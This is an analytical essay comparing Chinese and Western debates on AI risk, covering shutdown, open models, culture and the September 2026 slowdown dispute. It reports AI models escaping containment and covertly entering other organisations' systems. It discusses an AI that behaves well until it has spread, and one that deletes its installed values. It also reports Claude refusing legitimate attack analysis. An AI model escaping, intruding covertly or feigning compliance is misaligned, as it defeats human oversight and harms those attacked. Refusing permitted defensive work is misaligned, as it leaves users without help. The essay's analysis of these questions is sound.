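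Many Chinese researchers share Zhang's interest in giving AI a body. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a common plan in which a model learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, acts through a robot, and learns from what happens. This loop would be much slower than a software-only one, because a robot's actions take time in the physical world. The approach also suits China, which has too few advanced chips but makes a great many robots. Qian suspects that these circumstances have influenced what Chinese researchers believe, and that plentiful chips have influenced American researchers in the same way.

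The same argument has been going on in the West for years. Geoffrey Hinton thinks larger models will overcome some current faults, since predicting what comes next is a plausible account of how the brain learns. The American critic Gary Marcus thinks the current approach won't lead to real intelligence. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive who advises Peking University, makes the same point as Marcus and credits him. Some Chinese doubt about language models, like some of the alarm about AI, therefore came from the United States.

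Events have answered some of the doubts. Zhu listed mathematical reasoning among the things language models lack. According to Common Dreams, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. Six months earlier, Caixin's commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) had said that the brute-force approach was "hitting a wall".

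Chinese companies rely on language models, whatever their scientists say about the route. MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and Qian finds that almost all the leading companies are investing heavily in coding agents. Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for later advances, including in robotics.

Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. In his July letter, Tang defined general intelligence as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce ideas as original as the theory of relativity. Most people would call that superintelligence. This complicates jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in general intelligence but not in superintelligence. Tang also cited a Google DeepMind calculation in which no single model exceeds human level, but the number of copies grows tenfold every year and reaches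 100 million after five years. Tang thinks those copies together would amount to superintelligence.

### A tool or an agent?

Brian Tse compares AI with electricity and cars, which implies that a government can license and inspect AI and punish people who misuse it. Tse told AFP in the same Hürriyet Daily News report that Beijing does not see AI as a "god-in-a-box". Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, likewise says China wants AI for practical problems of development, while Americans pursue philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

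Official interest in general intelligence is compatible with this view, because a government can want very capable machines and still expect them to obey. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths towards general intelligence, and the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing treats advanced research and everyday use as equally important.

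In the interview that China Daily translated, however, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls general intelligence a tool but regards superintelligence as something like a living thing, with thoughts people may not understand. A person could therefore agree with Tse about today's AI and with Zeng about superintelligence.

Tang's plan lies between these views. He wants to build human ethics, social norms and national law into a model's basic values, so that it is loyal to the law without needing a filter. The result would be an obedient agent. Zhang Bo's claim that intelligent machines can't be completely obedient suggests that this would fail. The two are professors at the same university, and they disagree about one of the central questions in AI safety.

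Many Westerners worry about agents because laws work by influencing people. A car can't try to evade inspection, but OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 without being told to. A regulator could reply that OpenAI's failure to isolate them properly was ordinary negligence. The incident can therefore strengthen both views, like the ambiguous evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Yann LeCun, who thinks people project human behaviour onto machines, is closer to Tse than to Zeng.

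The science writer Fang Shimin combines parts of both positions in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (roughly, "How Great Is the Danger of AI Really?", 2026). Fang writes that people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have consumed too much science fiction, and that current AI isn't truly intelligent. Fang would therefore appear unconcerned in a survey that asked only about extinction, but thinks a loss of control could cause a major disaster and is becoming more likely, because AI that keeps rewriting itself might evolve as living things do.

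### Could a strong state pull the plug?

Another reason for Chinese calm is confidence in the state. Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* says Beijing's response to a rogue AI "could be simple": cut the power, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which summarises the same New York Times article, adds the example of the pandemic, when the authorities locked down entire cities and tracked millions of people.

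The argument is that a rogue system needs computers, the computers need electricity and a network, and the Chinese state controls both. One woman quoted in Minval Politika's summary asks how anyone could convince the Party that something living in a computer threatens it, when the Party can take away people's phones and turn off a city's electricity. She is explaining why officials would be hard to persuade, and may not share their confidence herself.

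The state might well be able to stop an AI system in a known data centre in China, but only if officials noticed the problem in time. After the July break-in, Anthropic checked its records and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The organisations did not know, according to The Tribune's *AI debate over humanity's future*. A system able to plan ahead might also behave well until copies of it were running in many places.

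The Chinese government also can't cut off the electricity to a model running in Virginia. A model running abroad could attack Chinese systems, as a team in California showed when it used AI to build a program that could have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. China would need American help to stop such an attack at its source. In September, the White House said the two governments would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, NDTV reports.

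Another problem is that China plans to integrate AI throughout society by 2035. A blackout that would be a nuisance now could by then close hospitals and stop food deliveries, so officials might hesitate when speed mattered most. The pandemic showed both the power of the state and its limits. Lockdowns held the virus back for almost three years, but it spread across China within weeks once the government abandoned them.

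Some people in the West also have confidence in an off switch. The Tribune reports that Amodei has proposed an AI "kill switch". Not all Chinese officials assume that a rogue system would be easy to stop. Chan reports that a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents.

### Which risks come first?

Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay is the clearest official ranking of AI risks. Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (roughly, "China's Double Fear of Artificial Intelligence"), a Bulgarian report that draws on Newsweek, says the essay appeared in the magazine China Cybersecurity and put political security first. Chen feared that hostile forces would use models outside Chinese control to spread false and harmful messages. His other concerns were attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data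 by foreign spies, limits on technology exports, challenges to social control, and AI in warfare.

The Straits Times names social stability as the top concern, which is compatible with the other account because the propaganda Chen worries about would unsettle society and so endanger the Party. Neither account includes extinction in the list.

The item on exports helps explain why Chen and Amodei want different policies. If China is short of technology, a slowdown that left American companies ahead would worsen one of Chen's six risks, while Amodei sees the same slowdown as protection against his worst case.

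Part of the difference could be about facts. Chen may think loss of control is unlikely or distant, in which case better evidence might change his ranking. O'Donovan and colleagues found that many Western researchers also worry more about misuse than about extinction. An intelligence chief in any country would probably think first of spies and hostile propaganda.

But people who agree on every probability can still rank the risks differently. Suppose two people put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at 2% and the chance of serious unrest caused by AI at 30% (invented numbers). The first considers loss of control 1,000 times as bad as unrest, so multiplying probability by harm gives 20 for loss of control and 0.3 for unrest, and loss of control ranks first. The second considers it only ten times as bad, which gives 0.2 and 0.3, so unrest ranks first. New evidence that doubled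 the 2% would reverse the second person's ranking. The first person's ranking would reverse only if the chance of losing control fell below 0.03%.

A person might choose the larger weight because of longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's possibly very long future is a moral priority. Chinese readers can find this argument in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (roughly, "Risks to Human Survival and Frontier AI Research"), an August 2026 Sina Finance column in which Yu Huashen explained longtermism sympathetically and described general intelligence before 2030 as likely.

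Political stability raises a deeper disagreement, because people may not agree on whether an outcome is bad, and better data about AI could not settle that. Chan lists a mass movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party among the things Chinese policymakers fear from AI. Many Americans would welcome such a movement if it were peaceful.

### Should anyone be able to download the best models?

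Companies that release open-weight models let anyone download the numbers that make up the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Liu Shengyu argues passionately for this in a blog post. He sees two possible futures. In one, AI frees people from work and raises everybody's living standards. In the other, a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, as in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second future, and says this is why he stays at DeepSeek, which gives its models away. He compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

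ChinaTalk found overwhelming support for the post on Chinese technology forums and sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese media. DeepSeek itself did not endorse the post. Many commenters also dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism, so support for open models may partly reflect suspicion of American motives.

The usual Western objection to open release is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Chan points out that leading Chinese models are nearly as powerful as the American ones and that terrorists might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open release also undermines the idea of shutting a model down, since the Chinese state can't switch off copies on computers in other countries.

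Tang's letter suggests one answer. OhmyNews argues that users who retrain a model can remove a filter but not the model's core values. This is still unproven, and Tang plans to spend billions of yuan studying models' inner workings, partly to check that such values actually guide the models.

Open models also help defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked Claude to help analyse the attack, but Claude refused, apparently because its safety rules did not distinguish studying a hack from committing one. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese model. Openness has strong supporters in the West too, including Hugging Face itself, an American company whose business is sharing models.

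Experts could measure how much open models help attackers and defenders, but much of the necessary testing hasn't happened. Chinese law does not require companies to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. Even with complete results, Liu would still have to judge whether a terrorist using an open model is more dangerous than a company with a monopoly.

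### Facts, values and disagreement within each country

Better evidence could narrow every one of these disputes, but by very different amounts.

| Dispute | Evidence that could narrow it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How much AI speeds up each round of AI research | Very little |
| Technical route | Whether language-based models keep gaining abilities, including in robots | What counts as general intelligence |
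| Tool or agent | Cases of systems evading rules without anyone's instruction | Whether to blame the system or its maker |
| Pulling the plug | Drills that time how fast operators notice and stop a runaway system | How much disruption to accept as a precaution |
| Priority | Better estimates of how likely each risk is | How much the Party's survival matters |
| Open models | How much they help attackers and defenders | Whom to trust with power |

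The disagreement over when AI takeoff will happen looks the easiest to resolve, but companies keep most of the relevant figures private. A scientist in Beijing who hears that takeoff is a year away can't check the claim against an American company's internal data.

On most of these disputes, the range of opinion within each country seems at least as wide as the typical difference between countries. At Tsinghua, for example, Tang is trying to build a model that trains itself, while Cai thinks AI is at a very early stage. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that the AI Impacts survey of researchers worldwide found a median estimate of 5–10% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, depending on the wording, but an average of 15–20%. The average is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

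Nobody has counted how many experts in each country hold each view, so any account of the typical difference is partly an impression. Thompson interviewed several China specialists in September 2026, and even they disagreed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take general intelligence and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Tang's later statements support his view.

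The importance of political stability may be an exception to this pattern, but we can't tell from published work. A Chinese expert can safely say that superintelligence is near, that language models are a dead end or that AI development should slow down, but not that the Party's survival matters less than Chen thinks it does.

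## Do cultural traditions explain the difference?

Cultural traditions probably influence the images and phrases Chinese writers use to discuss AI, but they explain little of why extinction gets less attention in China. Chinese thinkers have found reasons for both calm and alarm in the same classics, and attitudes to AI have changed much faster than traditions do.

### The case for culture

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist brings a creature to life and it turns on him. Many Western robot stories have the same plot, which may make it easier for Western readers to believe that AI will turn on its makers. According to Minval's summary of the New York Times article on Chinese scepticism, researchers in China find this plot foreign. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, is quoted as saying that Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity (天人合一)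 and sees people as part of nature. In this view, everything comes from nature, including AI, so technology seems more like a companion than a destroyer.

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, makes a fuller case. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons why there has been less panic in China:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place people at the top of the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a very capable AI could be one more kind of super-being.
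- The *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), an ancient text that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats constant change as normal. People who accept this may find an uncertain future less frightening.
- All three traditions stress improving oneself. Many Chinese philosophers therefore think that people should first correct their own faults, since irresponsible people won't create moral machines.

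Song (2021) repeats the claim about panic in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection of essays by philosophers that she edited. People also absorb a tradition through stories, sayings and school, so the explanation can apply to Chinese engineers who have never read Laozi, the founder of Daoism. If this explanation is right, culture is one source of real disagreement, because Chinese and American readers start from different assumptions about humanity's place in the world.

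Liang's view is also compatible with Brian Tse's remark to CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks, since culture could affect how experts describe a danger without affecting whether they recognise it.

The political economist Di Dongsheng focuses more on the American side. In *China's AI Strategy*, he likens the American pursuit of the singularity, the moment when machines surpass people, to a quest for divine enlightenment, and contrasts it with China's interest in practical uses. But Tang Jie's plan to put general intelligence ahead of profit at the Chinese company Z.ai does not fit this contrast well.

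### Problems with the argument

Liang and Song disagree about whether AI belongs to nature. Liang says it does and can therefore be a companion. Song says it is not a natural development, so respect for nature means guiding AI and sometimes suppressing it. She adds that many philosophers in China have been advocating this.

Song also concedes that human-centred thinking is still widespread in China as the country industrialises, so the classics may be a poor guide to what people there now believe. Many of the philosophers she describes doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than people. That doubt would be enough to keep them calm, whatever they thought of the classical ideas.

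A more basic problem is that someone who never thought humans superior may not mind a smarter machine, but would still mind being killed by one. A Buddhist who values all sentient beings has, if anything, more reason to object to the lifeless, paperclip-covered Earth in Bostrom's thought experiment than someone who cares only about people.

China has its own famous story of revolt. In the novel *Journey to the West*, the Monkey King, a nearly indestructible immortal, rampages through heaven and the gods can't stop him. The parallel with Frankenstein is imperfect, since the gods didn't make the Monkey King and he eventually becomes a Buddha. But the story still gives Chinese readers a familiar example of a powerful being that nobody can control.

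### Zhao Tingyang's alarm

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, compares building a self-aware superintelligence to creating our own Monkey King, and calls it reckless. He is known for reviving the ancient idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), a world order that excludes nobody, so he must be familiar with Chinese tradition.

An English translation of Zhao's long essay on AI was available in 2018. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding presented the essay as an important contribution and admitted never having heard of Zhao until a friend passed it on. The essay separates superintelligence, which Zhao considers an existential risk, from four nearer-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons.

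Zhao developed the argument about superintelligence in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), in the closing chapter of Song's collection and in a short book from 2022. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Ability alone does not make a machine dangerous. A program that beats everyone at Go is still a tool, and people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.
2. Current AI works within rules that people gave it. An AI that could reflect on its own system could write new rules, especially if it invented a language as flexible as human speech.
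3. Such an AI would put its own interests first. It would probably treat any moral code that people had installed as a virus and delete it.
4. Teaching it human desires and values would make it more dangerous, because these are what people fight over.
5. Even a kind superintelligence would leave people under a ruler of their own making. People therefore need safety conditions, including energy so abundant that humans and AI need not compete for it, and a mechanism that destroys any AI that tries to change its own program.
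6. Technical conditions are not enough, because someone has to control capital and power. Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the 2022 book, explains that a *tianxia* system would use worldwide authority to restrict high-risk behaviour.

Zhao draws on many Western ideas, including Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems, and a thought experiment that he tentatively credits to the novelist Isaac Asimov. But he can't simply have copied his main claims from Bostrom, because they contradict Bostrom's. Bostrom thinks a machine can be dangerous without being self-aware, and he looks for ways to give AI good values, while Zhao would rather it had no values at all.

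Zhao draws his reason for restraint from the *Book of Changes*. In his view, every invention should serve the book's idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the flourishing and continuation of life. That purpose also limits invention, so people should not develop a technology that could destroy the species. Song finds comfort about change in the same book.

Parts of Zhao's argument have become less convincing. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did harm without anyone having shown that they were self-aware. The self-destruct mechanism also has a gap, because an AI that writes the code for its successor is not changing its own program. Companies now pursue recursive self-improvement in this way. Zhao is still a counterexample, since the question here is whether someone steeped in Chinese philosophy can find superintelligence terrifying.

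### The same classics, different conclusions

Other Chinese philosophers also use tradition to argue for caution. In *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang start from the premise that people should not build everything they can. They recommend old principles such as "the Way governs technique" (以道驭术) and following nature to prevent AI's risks. Song cites the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi for his willingness to adapt, but the classic *Zhuangzi* also includes a story about a gardener who refuses a machine. He carries water in a jar and learns of a device that could irrigate a hundred plots a day, but won't use it because he believes ingenious devices lead to ingenious minds and spoil one's simplicity.

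Optimists don't always rely on tradition. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (roughly, "Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han Shuifa (2019) of Peking University says that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. Han remains hopeful because people improve their own intellect as they build better machines, and will have to guide their own evolution. This hope rests on human progress, which is almost the opposite of accepting a modest place in nature. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony. Their view resembles Liang's idea of a companion, but they base their argument on evolutionary theory and game theory.

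Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* (roughly, "Digital and Intelligent Governance in the AI Era"), appeals to "Eastern wisdom" as a way to balance the anxiety of modern life. Chen presents tradition as something people should return to, which suggests that it isn't already keeping them calm.

Zeng Yi is an example of how little valuing harmony tells us about how dangerous someone thinks AI is. The Berggruen Institute's announcement of the longer Chinese edition of *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists an essay by Zeng on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Six years later, Zeng made the call to slow down that China Daily translated.

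### Excuses and misunderstandings

People can also use cultural explanations to serve their own interests. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, warns that people with bad intentions can use local culture to justify ignoring important values. They can claim that their culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. A company that wanted to avoid safety tests could likewise say that Chinese people see AI as a friend. An American opponent of a treaty could use the same claim to argue that China will never take the risk seriously.

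Wong warns that people might misuse cultural claims, but this doesn't show that the claims are false. Liang, who works on AI safety for a living, is unlikely to be making excuses. Still, Wong's warning is a good reason to ask for evidence, and Song offers little beyond the texts. She describes what the classics teach and then suggests that "perhaps" this is why people in China are less alarmed.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that misunderstanding damages trust between East and West more, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. Zeng was one of the five authors. Their argument draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, and on several examples:

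- **Privacy.** Westerners often assume that Chinese people care little about it, but in November 2019 Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards.
- **Social credit.** Western media often described a single score for every Chinese citizen. Scholars found a collection of separate systems, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions.
- **Principles.** The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, much as Western documents do.
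- **Language.** A book on AI strategy by the Chinese company Tencent, with long discussions of ethics, received little coverage in English.

These examples show that outsiders have exaggerated some cultural differences. None of them concerns extinction, though, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues don't measure how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. They also acknowledge that two countries can adopt the same principle and apply it differently, and that deep disagreements will remain, for example about the individual and the state. The misunderstandings they describe are mostly about the other country, and people can have those while still understanding the argument for AI risk, whether they are Americans who are wrong about Chinese privacy law or Chinese engineers who are wrong about American life.

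Their more useful point may be that people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, have very different ideas of the person, yet both can support human rights. Similarly, Zhao could support a ban on self-modifying AI because of the *Book of Changes*, and a follower of Bostrom could support it because of the treacherous turn.

### Old traditions and recent changes

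Traditions more than two thousand years old can't alone explain why Chinese discussion of AI safety changed within two years, because the classics stayed the same during that time. In August 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a "significant shift" over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. Official language has also changed. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies Xi's speech at the conference as his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

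The Western half of the explanation has the same weakness. *Frankenstein* is more than two hundred years old, but Corvino recalls that AI safety still sounded like science fiction in 2019.

The Melbourne surveys found equal worry in China, the United States and Britain in late 2022, so the gap in worry is recent. This counts against the idea that culture sets the starting point and events then move people away from it. Culture fits the older gap in optimism better, but Confucian tradition can't explain why Nigeria is even more optimistic.

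Recent government messages fit the timing better than ancient philosophy does, since a government can change its message within a few years. Citizens also hear these messages often. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared official language about AI. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's AI law present the technology as a source of risk, while China's national AI plan ties it to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The comparison uses only a few documents and conversations with 25 professionals, and the Western documents focus more on people's rights than on their survival.

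If the cultural explanation is right, people in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore should be about as calm about AI as people in China, because Confucianism and Buddhism shaped those societies too. But between the two Melbourne surveys, worry rose in Japan and South Korea while it fell in China. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the changes don't show how worried people are in each country. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Korean philosophy differ in important ways. But if they differ too much to produce similar attitudes, it makes little sense to speak of an "Eastern" view of AI.

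Taiwan and Singapore would be a closer test of the cultural explanation, because most people in both have Chinese ancestry but live under different governments and read different news from people in mainland China. If they answered questions about extinction from AI much as people in Shanghai do, a shared tradition would be a plausible reason. If their answers were closer to those of Londoners, politics or exposure to Western arguments would look more important. Taiwan is the better test, since Singaporeans read a lot in English and have easier access to the Western debate.

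## When China rejects American warnings, does it reject the risk or the messenger?

In September 2026, Chinese officials and state media mostly rejected the messenger and the proposed slowdown. Several of the articles that attacked the American proposal also accepted that AI might escape human control. These articles didn't go as far as the American researchers who feared extinction within a decade, so the two sides probably disagree somewhat about the risk as well.

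### September 2026 in order

Chinese experts were discussing runaway AI before the American warnings began. CNA reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Two days later, a Tsinghua University research centre posted Xiao Qian's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) (roughly, "China and the US Should Jointly Build AI Safety"). Xiao, who helps run Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, found it encouraging that the two countries were starting to agree that AI safety is important.

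The warnings from Anthropic followed on 8 September. After Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, their colleague Samuel Marks added that this could happen in the next few years and that senior staff tended to worry most. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Marks as saying that companies carry on because they want the money and believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

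In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Amodei asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders check, but not to stop training them. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of someone else's. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

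The Chinese replies came quickly. On 13 September the Global Times published its "Cold War playbook" editorial. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports its charge that Amodei really wanted to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The next day a China Daily editorial called the three executives' statements a "coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial alleged that they wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering" the same day.

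Xi Jinping then went to Washington to meet President Trump, and said at the White House on 24 September that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had already written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits by November. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee calls the result paradoxical at first glance, because an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint.

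### What China accepted and what it refused

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Guo made his remark about fear-mongering when asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. His other complaints, about "confrontation and vicious competition", fit that question well. He was not responding to the claim that AI might kill everyone, so the remark is not proof that Beijing dismisses the risk of extinction.

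The main Chinese articles accepted some danger and refused something else:

| Article | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times editorial, 13 September | AI development carries a risk of loss of control | Excluding China, which would raise that risk |
| China Daily editorial, 14 September | Some risks are too large for either country alone | A slowdown planned by three American companies |
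| Global Times investigation, 18 September | "Legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion | The executives' motives |
| China Daily column, 23 September | Fears of AI outpacing human control are "not entirely unfounded" | Brakes, as opposed to steering |

Chinese authors also accepted both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement. China's new safety framework, which warned about it, came out on the same day as the China Daily editorial, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), the columnist Zhou Shuchun cites the break-in as a sign that models are gradually learning to improve themselves. That goes too far, since the break-in showed models evading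 containment, which is a different ability.

Within ten days, Xiao Qian both acknowledged the risks of AI and questioned Amodei's motives for warning about them. On 13 September, Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Someone can consistently think that AI safety is important and that a particular company is exploiting it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said in the same Global Times report that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate AI's dangers, but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

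Some of this is weak evidence that China accepts the risk. The Global Times editorial mentioned loss of control mainly to argue against leaving China out. The four articles in the table were also in English, so they were mainly for foreign readers. The framework is better evidence because the cybersecurity committee wrote it as guidance for Chinese developers.

The summit suggests that distrust of Amodei was not the only obstacle to a slowdown, since there was still none when Xi negotiated with Trump instead of an AI company. However, Trump never offered a slowdown, so Beijing did not have to say whether it would have accepted one. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

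Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium offers one explanation for both the editorials and the summit. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Beijing would probably reject that premise whoever put it forward.

### How distrust weakens a warning

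It can be rational to discount a warning because of who gives it. A warning is strong evidence only if the speaker is much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous (the numbers here are invented). An independent scientist would have an 80% chance of warning the public if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the scientist's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 17%. An executive who profits from sounding alarmed might have a 90% chance of giving the same warning if the danger were real and an 80% chance if it weren't, so the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 5.6%.

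Amodei's motives matter only for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as his statement that AI now speeds up AI research inside companies like Anthropic. Outside investigators have described the Hugging Face break-in, so his motives are no reason to doubt that it happened.

Chinese critics had specific grounds for suspicion. The Global Times investigation notes that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion on the stock market. It also lists the company's recent contracts for computing power, including $45 billion with one supplier and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. The reporters argue that Anthropic would behave differently if it truly believed in slowing down.

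That argument is weaker than it looks, because a company in a race may sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. This is roughly the situation Marks described. Amodei did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for rivals. But that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it only partly answers the suspicion.

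American export controls on chips had made Beijing wary of safety talks well before Amodei's essay. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials at first gave such talks "the cold shoulder". They were unhappy about the controls and agreed to talk only after concluding there was little downside.

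Anthropic then linked itself closely to those controls. In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, it credited export controls with protecting the American lead and urged Washington not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the paper in June as badly timed, since Trump and Xi had agreed that same month to start talks on AI. By September, Chinese readers who followed the subject had good reason to see Amodei more as an advocate of chip controls than as a safety campaigner.

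Chinese critics said that Amodei's plan would hold China back, which was one of its stated aims. The slowdown might not help China catch up either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months to test them, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. Amodei's fear of losing control may still be sincere, since a person can want both safety and an American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, praised the new incident channel while insisting on "holding the line on export controls".

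Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) cites Chinese experts who saw Amodei's alarm and Trump's dismissal of it as part of one American effort to contain China. If calling for a slowdown and mocking the idea both count as containment, nothing an American says about AI risk could refute these experts' suspicion.

The critics had read the essay, and some of them repeated its reasons, so unequal spread of ideas can't explain their rejection of it. Real disagreement doesn't fully explain it either, because they objected largely to who was speaking and what he wanted. In January People's Daily had printed Zeng Yi's argument for going slightly slower, and in November the Party journal Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival. Similar ideas therefore seem to get a better reception when they come from Chinese authors, although the comparison is imperfect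 because neither text asked anyone to restrict China's access to chips.

Westerners discount Chinese warnings in the same way. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that American critics expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls. One contributor grants that the critics may be right. He or she notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side at the only earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024.

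In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes about often hearing that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. As a counterexample, Sacks cites a September report on advanced AI, linked to China's internet regulator, that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and calls for tests before release. Sacks writes that one could mistake it at first glance for an American or European memo.

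### Defining risk as a form of power

A year before this dispute, a Tsinghua commentator had turned this kind of suspicion into a general theory. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) begins by observing that experts at one conference after another agree that AI may threaten human survival, and then their countries go back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is real, even survival can't unite people.

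Dong argues that the US, Europe and China now compete to define AI risk. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so each side promotes the definition that suits it. A side gains power when others accept its definition as scientific consensus. When Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, they present American companies both as the source of the danger and as essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, which suits its experience as a regulator. Dong applies the same analysis to China, which challenges Western dominance by describing AI safety as a "global public good".

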